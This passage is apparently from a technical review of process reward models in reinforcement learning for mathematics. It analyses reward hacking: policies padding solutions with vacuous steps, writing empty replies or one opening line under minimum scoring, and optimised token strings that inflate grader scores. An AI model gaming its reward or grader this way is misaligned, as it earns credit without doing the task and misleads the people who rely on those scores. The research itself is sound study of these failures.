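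Averaging remains a common precaution. *rePIRL* (2026), a method that trains a PRM alongside the policy, uses the average step reward instead of the total when it updates the PRM, with the stated aim of reducing reward hacking. Averaging keeps the score from growing without limit as steps are added, but easy steps can still dilute the effect of bad ones.

### Why a charge for each step fails

Another common fix is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from every step score. A padding step still increases the total reward whenever its score is higher than the penalty. The penalty would work only if it were higher than the scores of padding steps but lower than those of useful steps, and padding steps often score as high as useful ones or higher. The table gives the net reward for three kinds of step, with illustrative scores.

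| Charge per step | Near-empty step (0.15) | Hard, useful step (0.80) | Vacuous step (0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.10 | +0.55 | +0.70 |
| 0.90 | −0.75 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| 0.96 | −0.81 | −0.16 | −0.01 |

A per-step penalty of 0.25 would have removed the incentive for the words and emoji at the end of the 146.42 solution, but not for the plan at its start. A penalty of 0.96 removes the incentive for vacuous steps that score 0.95, but hard and useful steps then lose more reward than vacuous ones. The step scores then encourage the policy to finish as soon as possible, and only the reward for the answer counteracts this.

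Agents do respond to that incentive. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested positive and negative rewards in simple simulated environments. Agents that earned a positive reward at every step always kept going until the time limit and failed to learn the task. With a negative reward at every step, agents learned well if completing the task was the only way to end an episode. If an episode could also end in other ways, they finished sooner but succeeded less often. Writing a solution is more like this last case, because the policy can stop at any point, whether its answer is right or wrong.

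There is also an argument against penalising length at all. Setlur and colleagues point out that a model may need trivial or repetitive steps to reach an answer. A fixed penalty per step applies whether or not the step helped.

A penalty that grows with each step does limit the total. Gao and colleagues describe their length penalty as constant, but their formula multiplies it by the step's number, so step k loses k times the constant c. With c = 0.01, padding steps that score 0.95 each raise the total until about step 95, when it reaches about 45, nine times the reward of 5 for a correct answer. With c = 0.1, the total peaks at about 4, below the reward for a correct answer. But from the tenth step on, every step lowers the total, even one that the solution needs. The penalty in effect favors one length for all problems, easy or hard.

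### What discounting changes

Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step that the policy takes before receiving it. Padding steps that each score s then add at most s/(1 − γ) to the return, however many there are. If s = 0.95, that limit is 95 with γ = 0.99 and 9.5 with γ = 0.9.

Discounting also makes delay costly, since the reward for the answer arrives only at the end of the solution. If the text after a certain point is worth V, a padding step inserted there changes the value from V to s + γV. It pays whenever

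s > (1 − γ) · V

Just before the end of a correct solution, V is the 5 points for the answer. With γ = 0.99, the delay reduces the return by 0.05 and the padding adds 0.95. The two amounts are equal only when γ falls to 0.81. At that discount, the first step of a ten-step solution gets credit for only about 0.75 of the 5 points, less than the 0.95 it would get for one vacuous step. For a solution that is going to fail and has no other reward left to collect, V is 0 and padding increases the return at any discount.

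### Three tests with repeated text

Gao and colleagues also tested the rewards without training a policy. They added repetitive text to a correct solution and compared the padded version's return with the original's. If the padded version earns more, the reward favours repetition. Their example is a word problem about sharing out 220 baseball cards, and the correct answer is 110.

| Text added to the correct solution | Rewards under which the padded version earned more |
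|---|---|
| Nonsense steps at the end, such as "Step done." and "Step end." | Summed step scores; length penalty |
| Copies of a step from the middle | Summed step scores; length penalty |
| Copies of the last sentence, which gives the answer | Length normalisation and length penalty, after enough copies |

The length penalty failed in all three tests. Length normalisation failed when the repeated text was the correct answer, as expected with averaging. A correct final answer is likely to score near the top, so repeating it raises the mean, while nonsense steps should score below the solution's average and lower it. The researchers' own remedies, which cap the step scores or reward differences between them, limited the return in the first two tests.

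The tests show which text scores higher, but not whether a policy would find it. For summed scores, the training run provides evidence that a policy would, since the run's final steps look much like the nonsense the researchers wrote by hand.

### Later evidence

Gao and colleagues published their result in 2024, and the failed runs in the table used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters and a PRM trained on automatic labels. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a different algorithm and a PRM trained on human labels. Training on summed scores collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse, but taking the minimum score instead of the sum kept training stable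 for far longer.

Cheng and colleagues also attribute the problem to summing step scores, which makes the range of possible returns grow with the number of steps. But their policy wrote planning steps, which scored well, and never went on to solve the problem, rather than padding its solutions. Their PRM gave negative scores to wrong steps, so attempting a solution after the plan could lower the total reward. The experiment is strong evidence that summing is dangerous even with a larger model and better labels, but weaker evidence that it usually leads to extra steps.

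*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared process and outcome rewards on small models. Models trained on process rewards alone wrote overlong solutions that often contradicted themselves. In one example, the model kept repeating the same opening phrase instead of solving an easy geometry problem.

The same incentive appeared outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for resembling human critics. The first version of the reward measured recall, the share of the human critics' points that the model also made. An extra critique can raise recall but never lower it, and the model learned to write far too many. The researchers switched to an F1 score, which also penalizes irrelevant critiques. Late in training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome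 reward fell. The researchers then told the grader to check for repeated arguments before comparing the critiques.

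## Why scoring by the worst step rewards short or empty answers

Step inflation works because each extra step adds to the return. If a solution earns only its lowest step score, extra good steps add nothing. But the policy can raise that score by leaving out steps that are likely to score badly, which on a hard problem are usually the steps needed to solve it. Some policies trained this way ended up writing a single opening line or nothing.

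### Turning the minimum into a return

When researchers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they often score each solution by the minimum or the product of its step scores. In a blog post on their method, PURE, Cheng, Li and colleagues argue that the return in training should follow the same rule instead of the usual discounted sum. They chose the minimum, and *Stop Summation* calls the result min-form credit assignment. If w is the worst step, the return at step t is

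Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

The steps up to the worst one all receive its score, because they led to it. Later steps receive nothing, because they cannot raise the minimum.

Cheng and colleagues implement this without changing how the training code computes returns. They multiply each step score by a weight and then add up the results as before:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

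The weights are a softmax of the negative scores, so they are positive, sum to 1 and are largest for the lowest score. Lowering the temperature T puts more weight on the lowest score. As T approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its score and the returns match the definition exactly. The table shows this for a solution with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, without discounting.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
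|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Return, sum | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Return, exact minimum | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Weight at T = 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.988 | 0.002 |
| Return at T = 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| Return at T = 1 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

At T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used in training, the returns are almost the same as with the exact minimum. At T = 1, the return at the first step is closer to the solution's average score, 0.73, than to its minimum.

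Padding now raises the score very little. Ten padding steps that score 0.95 would raise the sum from 2.9 to 12.4, but they leave the exact minimum at 0.3 and raise the softmax version with T = 0.1 only from 0.31 to 0.32. The softmax version is a weighted average, so enough padding can outweigh the worst step, but reaching 0.66 would take about 800 such steps, roughly as many as the maximum solution length allows.

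The choice of rule made a large difference in one of the paper's training examples, a nine-step solution to a problem about complex numbers. The first three steps were planning. The PRM scored the first four steps between 0.75 and 0.99, and four of the last five below zero. With summed scores, the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all six solving steps had negative returns, so an update would have encouraged planning and discouraged solving. With min-form credit at T = 1, all nine returns were negative, and the lowest was at the first step with a negative score.

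Cheng and colleagues compare this to a verified outcome reward, which lowers the probability of every step when the final answer is wrong. But the answer printed in their example, 6 − 5i, is correct, so a verified reward would have raised the probability of all nine steps. Min-form credit distributes the PRM's scores over the steps more sensibly than a sum does, but it cannot correct errors in those scores.

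The rule also loses some of the detail that made step scores attractive. All steps up to the worst one get the same return, so a sound opening gets the same return as the mistake that follows it. Steps after the worst one get zero, even if they are excellent. If the baseline is positive, their advantage is negative, and training makes the policy less likely to write them.

### Fewer steps, higher scores

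The table compares the same solution with three altered versions, assuming that adding or removing steps doesn't change the scores of the others.

| Solution | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written (0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9) | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| With ten padding steps at 0.95 | 12.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Without the third step | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| First step only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The padded version has the highest sum, while the version that stops after one step without reaching an answer has the highest minimum and product.

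Writing fewer steps raises the expected score even if the policy cannot predict which step will fail. Suppose each step of a real solution has an independent 5% chance of containing a mistake, and that a step scores 0.1 if it contains a mistake and 0.95 otherwise. The expected minimum is then 0.91 for one step, 0.61 for ten and 0.40 for twenty. A true statement that makes no attempt at the problem always scores 0.95, so the policy gains more by avoiding problems that need longer solutions.

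Multiplying the step scores favours shorter solutions even when every step is correct, because each score below 1 lowers the total. Twenty correct steps scored at 0.95 have a minimum of 0.95 but a product of only 0.36. Lightman and colleagues note that their product rule has a slight bias against solutions with more steps. This hardly mattered when they used it to choose among finished solutions, where the product reached 78.2% accuracy and the minimum 77.6%. A preference for shorter solutions is also partly justified in selection, because longer reasoning has more places to go wrong. But the candidates in selection are mostly attempts to solve the problem, whereas a policy in training can learn to stop attempting it.

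*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) writes the probability that a partial solution is correct as the product of the probabilities that its steps are correct, which gives the product of step scores a natural interpretation. This works if each score covers only its own step, given that the earlier ones are right. If each score already covers all the steps so far, multiplying them counts the same possible errors several times and lowers the scores of longer solutions more.

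Deleting a step may also change the scores of the steps that remain. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested this by removing one step from a solution, rescoring the shortened solution, substituting it for another candidate in a pool of 32, and recording whether the selected solution changed. On average across seven scoring models and two benchmarks, selection by product changed 10.1 percentage points more often than selection by minimum, and 9.6 points more often than selection by geometric mean, which corrects the product for length. The minimum is less sensitive because, with the other scores fixed, it rises only if the deleted step had the single lowest score, while the product rises if the deleted step scored below 1.

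The PRMs' scores did reflect some of the damage, since deleting a step that the argument needed raised the product less often than deleting a redundant one. The effect was also small for Qwen's PRM, with a gap of 0.7 points between product and geometric mean on grade-school problems. Zheng tested only selection and does not claim that a policy would learn to shorten its reasoning. The evidence for that comes from training runs.

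Zhang and colleagues found that selecting solutions by the minimum or product of their step scores worked well for PRMs trained on human or judge labels, but that using the last score worked much better for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels. PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels estimate the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer, so a low score in the middle of a solution does not necessarily mean the solution is wrong. In the earlier fraction example, a solution that squares both sides, checks its roots and correctly reports 14 would still have a minimum of at most 0.375, the score of the squaring step. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their PRM on human correctness labels.

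### The whole solution in one step

Cheng and colleagues saw two ways for a policy to exploit their reward by writing very few steps. The first came from the baseline. One natural choice is to subtract the average reweighted score per step, b, taken over the other solutions to the same problem. Leaving out the verified reward and discounting, the advantage at step t is then

Aₜ = Σⱼ≥ₜ (rⱼ* − b)

The calculation subtracts b once for every remaining step. But the reweighted scores of a solution add up to roughly its minimum, however many steps it has. More steps therefore mean more subtractions with no larger total to offset them. With a total of 0.6 and a baseline of 0.2 per step, the advantage at the first step is:

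| Steps in the solution | Total of reweighted scores | Total baseline subtracted | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.6 |

The training code treated a blank line as the boundary between steps, so the policy could reduce the number of steps without writing less. It learned to leave out blank lines and write its whole solution as one step. In one example, it had to find a median of a triangle with two sides of 34 and one of 32. It placed two sides along the axes of a coordinate grid, although a triangle with those lengths has no right angle, and got √545 instead of 30. The PRM could give the whole solution only one score, so it could not score the mistaken step separately.

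The bias depends on the sign of b. If the other solutions have negative average scores, b is negative, so subtracting it adds to the advantage at every step and the formula favours more steps. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by subtracting a single baseline from the return at each token instead of one for each remaining step. They didn't need to change the PRM because the flaw was in the algorithm around it.

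### Scoring an empty answer

In the second exploit, the policy wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing, and the PRM scored these responses highly. Cheng and colleagues found that training on PRM scores alone eventually led to this exploit, and they call the outcome inevitable with current discriminative PRMs.

They trace it to the PRM scoring each step from only the problem and the steps so far. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error and could precede a good solution, so a high score is not absurd at that point. The failure to solve the problem becomes apparent only when the response ends, and the PRM does not score the ending. Summing the step scores can at least reward the policy for continuing after a high-scoring first step. Under the minimum, another step can only leave the return unchanged or lower it.

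This blind spot is common. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) finds that most PRMs still process steps strictly from left to right, and adds a second pass from right to left so that later steps can inform the scores of earlier ones. That should help when a step looks fine until a later one contradicts it. It is less clear that it would help with an empty response such as "Thank you.", which has no later steps. The PRM would also need to learn that a finished response without a solution is bad, and datasets of attempted solutions contain few such responses.

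Cheng and colleagues suggest generative PRMs as another possible remedy, though they did not test one. Instead, they added verified answers for some of the problems. A simpler check would be to give no reward to any response without a final answer. A response of "Thank you." would then get no reward, but the policy could still write a short remark followed by a guess.

### Two PRMs, two exploits

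Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE's code and min-form credit to compare two PRMs as training rewards. Both PRMs started from the same 14-billion-parameter language model and learned from the solutions in PRM800K. The supervised PRM used the human labels, while the unsupervised PRM used the language model's own judgements. When used to select one of eight solutions, the two PRMs averaged 60.0% and 60.1% accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

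They behaved very differently as training rewards. The researchers trained three Qwen2.5 policies for up to 532 iterations, with three runs for each combination of policy and reward. The table shows the results when the PRM was the only reward.

| Policy | Supervised PRM | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Empty or near-empty responses from about iteration 30 | A single opening step from about iteration 100 |
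| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapse within 50 iterations | No sign of reward hacking |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapse after several hundred iterations | No sign of reward hacking |

Under the supervised PRM, all three policies ended up writing empty or extremely short responses, sometimes just a blank line. The PRM scored these at about 0.65. That isn't especially high, but a real solution beats it only if every step scores above 0.65. In the illustration above, a ten-step attempt with a 5% chance of a mistake per step averages 0.61. Later in training, a policy sometimes switched from blank responses to continuing the prompt's instructions, with lines such as "If you need to use variables or special functions, define them clearly".

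With the unsupervised PRM, Qwen2.5-7B learned a different exploit, which was to write a sensible first step and stop. When asked to solve (c − 23)/2 = (2c + 5)/7, it wrote that it would cross-multiply, copied out the equation and stopped, and scored 0.98. When asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it correctly split the problem into 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and scored 0.99 without solving either equation. The examples Gadetsky and colleagues print, from iterations 100 to 500, all score between 0.94 and 0.99.

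If a step score is supposed to measure correctness, these high scores are accurate, because the steps are correct and would make good openings. A more accurate PRM would give them the same scores, so better labels alone would not remove this exploit. The exploit comes from a rule that gives a correct first step as much reward as a complete solution. The blank lines are different, because a PRM could reasonably be trained to give them low scores.

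To find out why the two PRMs failed differently, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third with the supervised method, using step labels produced by the unsupervised PRM. Under this PRM, Qwen2.5-7B no longer collapsed to trivial responses but wrote complete solutions as one long step, although the prompt asked for blank lines between steps. In the printed example, it correctly found that 4 is the largest whole number n for which 1/3 + n/7 is less than 1, and checked that 5 was too large, all in one step.

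If a model writes its whole solution as one step, the PRM gives it only one score, which is also the minimum, so a weak line no longer gets a low score of its own. The per-step baseline is probably not the cause, since the researchers used PURE's code and training setup. This exploit is fairly harmless for anyone who only wants correct answers, as long as the solutions stay sound, but the PRM can no longer locate the error when a solution goes wrong.

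Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that the type of reward hacking depends mainly on the pattern of labels, not on the training method. The third PRM is good evidence that labels matter, because changing only the labels removed the empty responses. The evidence that the training method matters little is weaker. The unsupervised PRM led to an opening step and the third PRM to a full solution, yet the researchers count both as one-step hacking. They also tested the third PRM on only one policy.

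Minimum scoring can still produce good policies before or without a collapse, as it did in PURE's experiments. With the unsupervised PRM as its only reward, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% on the three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% after training on verified answers. Even with the supervised PRM, it averaged 45.8% at the last checkpoints saved before reward hacking. Keeping that gain depends on stopping training in time, and the PRM's score rises when the hacking begins.

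Adding verified answers for a tenth of the data did not stop any of the three policies from collapsing when trained with the supervised PRM. In one run, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy collapsed earlier than it had with the PRM alone. Cheng and colleagues had found the same proportion helpful with their own PRM. Selection tests did not predict these failures.

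## What process reward models overrate in a step

A policy can exploit the rule that combines step scores even if every score is right. It can also exploit errors in the scores by learning to write whatever the PRM overrates. Researchers look for such errors by editing solutions. The PRM overrates a wording if switching to it raises the score without changing the reasoning. If an edit breaks the reasoning and the score barely changes, the score depends on something other than valid reasoning.

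### Edits that keep or break the meaning

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called PRM-BiasBench. GPT-4o made eight kinds of edits to ProcessBench solutions or their questions. Four kinds keep the meaning, and the other four should lower the reward model's score. GPT-4o also checked the edits, and the researchers manually reviewed those that changed a score by more than 0.5.

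The researchers tested two open PRMs, each with 7 billion parameters. The Qwen team's PRM scores each step for correctness, so they used the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, so they used its score for the last step. The table shows the mean change in score after each edit.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
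| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More wordy | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Less wordy | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unsupported assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question from another problem | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording hardly affected the scores from Skywork's and Qwen's PRMs, while changing numbers lowered both sharply. The two PRMs differed most on added assumptions. The paper's example adds the assumption that a and b are both greater than 20 to a solution of a remainder problem. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of a right answer, which stays much the same if no later line uses the assumption, so a small penalty is consistent with that estimate. Qwen's PRM penalised the addition, as a PRM that judges correctness should.

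The paper's text contradicts its table of means on how the PRMs score a solution paired with a question from another problem. According to the text, Skywork's PRM reliably penalises the mismatch, with the distribution of score changes peaking at a drop of about 0.8, while Qwen's keeps its scores high. The means suggest the opposite. Skywork's scores changed by −0.20 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of them could have dropped by 0.8 or more. According to a figure caption, Qwen's PRM also misses added assumptions, but its mean penalty for them is 0.78. The paper's conclusion that the two PRMs have opposite blind spots rests on these comparisons, so it is much less secure than the finding about wording.

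### Consistency in place of validity

Removing the question lowered the Qwen PRM's score by only 0.07, which suggests that it scored most solutions without relying much on the problem. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) had found the same with Skywork's PRMs and with a PRM and an ORM from the open-source RLHFlow project. Removing the question generally changed scores less than removing half the solution. Changing the numbers in the question had a much larger effect.

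They also used the altered inputs to select solutions. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Input to the PRM | Skywork 7B, best of 16 (%) | RLHFlow 8B, best of 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No selection, one solution per problem | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 67.4 | 33.0 |
| Solution only | 67.2 | 31.1 |
| Solution with a question from another problem | 64.7 | 23.2 |

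Selection using Skywork's PRM gained 3.0 points with the question and 2.8 without it, while selection using RLHFlow's PRM gained 8.2 and 6.3. With the wrong question, selection using Skywork's PRM gained almost nothing, and selection using RLHFlow's did worse than no selection.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is internally consistent, not whether it follows from the problem. The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A written solution usually repeats the numbers it uses, and a human marker could also spot an algebra slip without seeing the question. The results for mismatched questions show that the PRMs do use the question when they have it. But some errors, such as overlooking a condition, can only be found by reading the problem carefully, and a PRM that mostly checks each line against earlier ones is likely to be poor at finding them.

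*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly. It used GPT-4o to insert eight types of errors into correct solutions from PRM800K, and a ninth category contains only correct alternative solutions. The benchmark has 6,216 test cases, and its score combines F1 for correct steps with F1 for wrong ones. Random guessing scores 50. When a solution left out a necessary condition or premise, 14 open PRMs averaged 54.4, compared with 81.6 for people. The human figure comes from three volunteers and 50 cases per category, but the gap is too large to be explained by the small sample.

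### True steps that achieve nothing

PRMs did even worse at finding redundant steps, which can be removed without harming the solution. They averaged 50.5 in this category, no better than guessing, while people scored 80.2. The largest Qwen PRM, with 72 billion parameters, scored 50.4, although it averaged 73.9 on the four categories of unsound reasoning. The highest-scoring model, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 that reasons before it answers, reached 68.5.

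A high score overrates a redundant step only when the score is used as a training reward. The step is true, so a PRM trained on Lightman and colleagues' labels, which count neutral steps as good, should score it highly.

One of the benchmark's test cases shows how well such steps can score. The problem is to compute (1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8), which equals 1/8. The solution correctly reduces this to a product of squared sines but then uses a formula for a sum of sines. The table gives scores out of 100 from *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM and ReasonEval-7B, another open PRM.

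| Step | What it does | ReasonEval-7B | *Math-Shepherd* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names the expression x | 89.1 | 87.5 |
| 4 | Correctly rewrites two of the cosines | 20.5 | 76.9 |
| 7 | Announces that only the sines remain | 84.1 | 79.1 |
| 9 | States the formula for a sum of sines | 79.1 | 78.5 |
| 12 | Evaluates the sum wrongly | 49.2 | 73.8 |
| 13 | Concludes that the sum is √2 | 35.1 | 73.8 |
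| 15 | States that x = 1/8 without deriving it | 6.3 | 35.8 |

Both PRMs gave their highest score to step 1, which only names the expression. ReasonEval gave its second-highest score to step 7, which announces what comes next. These two steps can't be wrong, but they don't solve any part of the problem. *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM also scored the false lines, 12 and 13, almost as high as the useful rewriting in step 4.

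In one example, PRMBench labels steps 8 to 15 as wrong, but the formula in step 9 is a true identity. The first false calculation comes in step 12, where ReasonEval's score does drop. So some of the errors that PRMs "miss" in PRMBench are true statements that don't help solve the problem. Song and colleagues chose this example to illustrate errors, so it is weak evidence of how common they are.

Restating earlier steps can raise the score of a whole solution. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) collected 4,687 solutions written by a Llama 3 model and planted a mistake in about half of them. They then inserted steps that restated or rechecked earlier ones. The table shows how often a solution's score rose by more than 10%, and how much the correlation between score and correctness fell.

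| PRM | Solutions whose score rose by over 10% | Correlation before | Change in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6% | 0.434 | −0.089 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 0.395 | −0.093 |
| *Math-Shepherd* | 22.4% | 0.381 | −0.128 |
| Skywork | 11.8% | 0.412 | −0.048 |
| RLHFlow | 1.9% | 0.100 | +0.059 |

The analysis averages the step scores, so the increases are the dilution described earlier, measured here on real PRMs. On a scale from 0 to 1, a score above 0.91 cannot rise by 10%, so the increases must come from solutions that started with lower scores, which are more likely to contain mistakes. RLHFlow's apparent robustness means little because its scores barely tracked correctness in the first place.

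The study is a preprint. It lists a Skywork PRM with 8 billion parameters, whereas other papers describe versions with 1.5 and 7 billion, and people checked only 500 of the edited solutions. Its ranking of individual PRMs is less reliable than its general finding that PRMs can reward restatement.

### Plausible mistakes

Some PRMs approve most wrong steps as well as most correct ones. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, compared several models on PRMBench, including two generative PRMs, ThinkPRM and GenPRM. Their table reports accuracy on each kind of step, which converts to these acceptance rates:

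| Model | Correct steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4 | 69.3 |
| ThinkPRM-7B, generative | 83.3 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a grader | 82.9 | 41.8 |
| GenPRM-7B, generative | 52.3 | 26.1 |

Agrawal and colleagues call this an overcredit bias and attribute it partly to training data in which correct steps outnumber wrong ones. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct. They argue that accepting a wrong step does more harm than rejecting a correct one, because a search can recover from a rejection by trying again. If 20% of solutions are correct, and a pass-or-fail grader accepts all of those and half of the wrong ones, a solution picked from the accepted ones has a one-in-three chance of being correct, however many solutions the policy writes.

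In training, the effect is exponential. The best policy under a KL penalty with weight β writes each step with a probability proportional to

π_ref(step) · exp( r(step) / β )

where r is the step's score and π_ref is the reference model. If β is 0.1 and the PRM overrates a step by 0.4, that factor makes the step e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely, relative to its alternatives, as it would be with the right score.

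Some PRMs reject many correct steps. GenPRM rejected almost half of them, and Song and colleagues found that Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM accepted only 30.1%. These rates depend on the cut-off that turns a score into a verdict, whereas reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves. A PRM that gives correct steps 0.95 and wrong ones 0.7 accepts everything at a cut-off of 0.5, but it still ranks correct steps above wrong ones. A mistake that scores almost as high as a correct step is more worrying, as in *Math-Shepherd*'s scores for the sines problem.

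A mistake's position also affects whether a PRM scores it highly. In PRMBench, *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM and ReasonEval-7B detected errors more reliably the later the errors appeared in a solution, while the commercial language models were about equally accurate throughout. These two PRMs are therefore more likely to give a high score to an early mistake, even though the later steps build on it.

Generative grading helps somewhat. Average accuracy across correct and wrong steps is 67.1% for ThinkPRM and 70.6% for GPT-4o, compared with 63.0% for Qwen's PRM, but GenPRM is no better at 63.1%. Shihab and colleagues also tested a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters as a prompted critic. The correlation between its scores and correctness started at a modest 0.340, and none of their edits lowered it by more than 0.014, but nobody trained a policy against this critic. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*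 (2025) reports that superficial patterns can also cause generative reward models that check solutions against a reference answer to wrongly approve them.

### Length, confidence and connectives

The evidence on length is mixed. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to lengthen steps without changing their meaning, and the longer versions scored higher. In PRM-BiasBench, wordier solutions scored very slightly lower. The results may differ partly because PRM-BiasBench records only the last or lowest score in a solution, so it could miss higher scores for wordy steps elsewhere.

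Selection experiments give some evidence that PRMs favour length. When Zheng, Zhu and colleagues corrected the Qwen PRM's scores for length and used them to choose among 16 solutions, the average length of the chosen solutions fell from about 440 to 274. This drop is expected, because the correction directly penalises length. But accuracy also rose from 59.5% to 61.7%, which would be unlikely if the extra length had reflected better reasoning.

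Confident wording has little effect by itself. Shihab and colleagues added markers such as "clearly" and "by definition", which raised scores by more than 10% in 2.8% to 13.9% of solutions, depending on the PRM. Reordering the steps had a larger effect, even when each step still came after the ones it depended on. It raised scores by more than 10% in 32.8% of solutions for Math-Shepherd and 30.2% for Skywork. People judged that 11.3% of the reordered solutions in their sample were no longer valid, so some of the score changes may reflect real damage to the solutions. On PRMBench, PRMs did better on mistakes stated with great confidence than on any other type of error, averaging 64.2.

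Connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus" seem to inflate a PRM's score more when an optimiser chooses them. Tiwari and colleagues searched for token strings that raise a PRM's score for flawed solutions. They optimised each string on eight solutions to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, and tested it on eight solutions to problems from the 2025 exam. The table shows the mean score on the 2025 solutions with and without a 100-token string.

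| PRM | Without the string | With the string |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The successful strings consisted mostly of mathematical connectives and formatting. Only the smallest PRM was badly fooled, and the test used only eight solutions. The Qwen result also reflects the scoring rule. The strings for Skywork's PRMs went at the end of a solution, where the score is read, whereas Qwen's score was the minimum over all steps, so a string had to improve the worst one. An optimised string of 100 tokens is also very different from an ordinary "Therefore", and the small effect of "clearly" suggests that single words raise the score little.

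### Two policies trained on PRM scores

These strings are not natural text, so Tiwari and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training would expose a PRM's weaknesses. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 2024 AIME problems with PRM scores as the only reward. One run used Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM and the other used Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM.

When a policy was trained against Skywork's PRM, its average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but its accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate solutions that were still wrong. Since this PRM estimates the chance of a correct answer, an accurate average score would have stayed close to 0.04.

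The researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems, without changing the mathematics, to find out how much of the gain came from style.

| Solutions | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing the solutions removed 0.169 of that increase, or 43%. The paper attributes this part to style and the other 57% to content. But content that survives rephrasing is not necessarily better reasoning, and accuracy on the training problems had hardly improved, so much of the 57% may be undeserved too. The comparison also has no control using rephrased solutions from the untrained policy. If rephrasing lowered their scores as well, learned style would account for less than 43% of the increase.

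Qwen's PRM led to a simpler exploit. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Like the correct opening lines that Gadetsky and colleagues saw, the sentence contains no mistake.

Both runs used problems that the policy could hardly solve, so its accuracy had little room to fall and it rarely produced correct solutions for a good reward to reinforce. A verified outcome reward would also have given it almost nothing to learn from, and the paper reports no such run for comparison. The experiment is good evidence that these PRM scores can rise without any improvement in reasoning, but it does not show how the same PRMs would affect a policy that already solves a fair share of its training problems.

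### Are PRMs fluency detectors?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs work as "fluency detectors" and do not verify reasoning, but the results of their own edits are hard to reconcile with this. A fluency detector's scores should change when the text becomes clumsy or wordy, but not when a number in the question is changed, because the solution reads exactly as well as before. Both PRMs' scores changed when the number was changed, but not when the text became clumsy or wordy.

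The label best fits Skywork's smallest PRM, which was the only one that the optimised strings fooled badly. The 43% also comes from its run. But the editing experiment used the 7-billion-parameter version, which hardly reacted to rephrasing and largely resisted the strings. A single PRM could still be stable under ordinary edits and have a style that a policy can exploit, because GPT-4o's edits change the wording without aiming for a higher score, whereas training pushes the policy towards the wording that scores highest. Testing this would require running both experiments on the same PRM.

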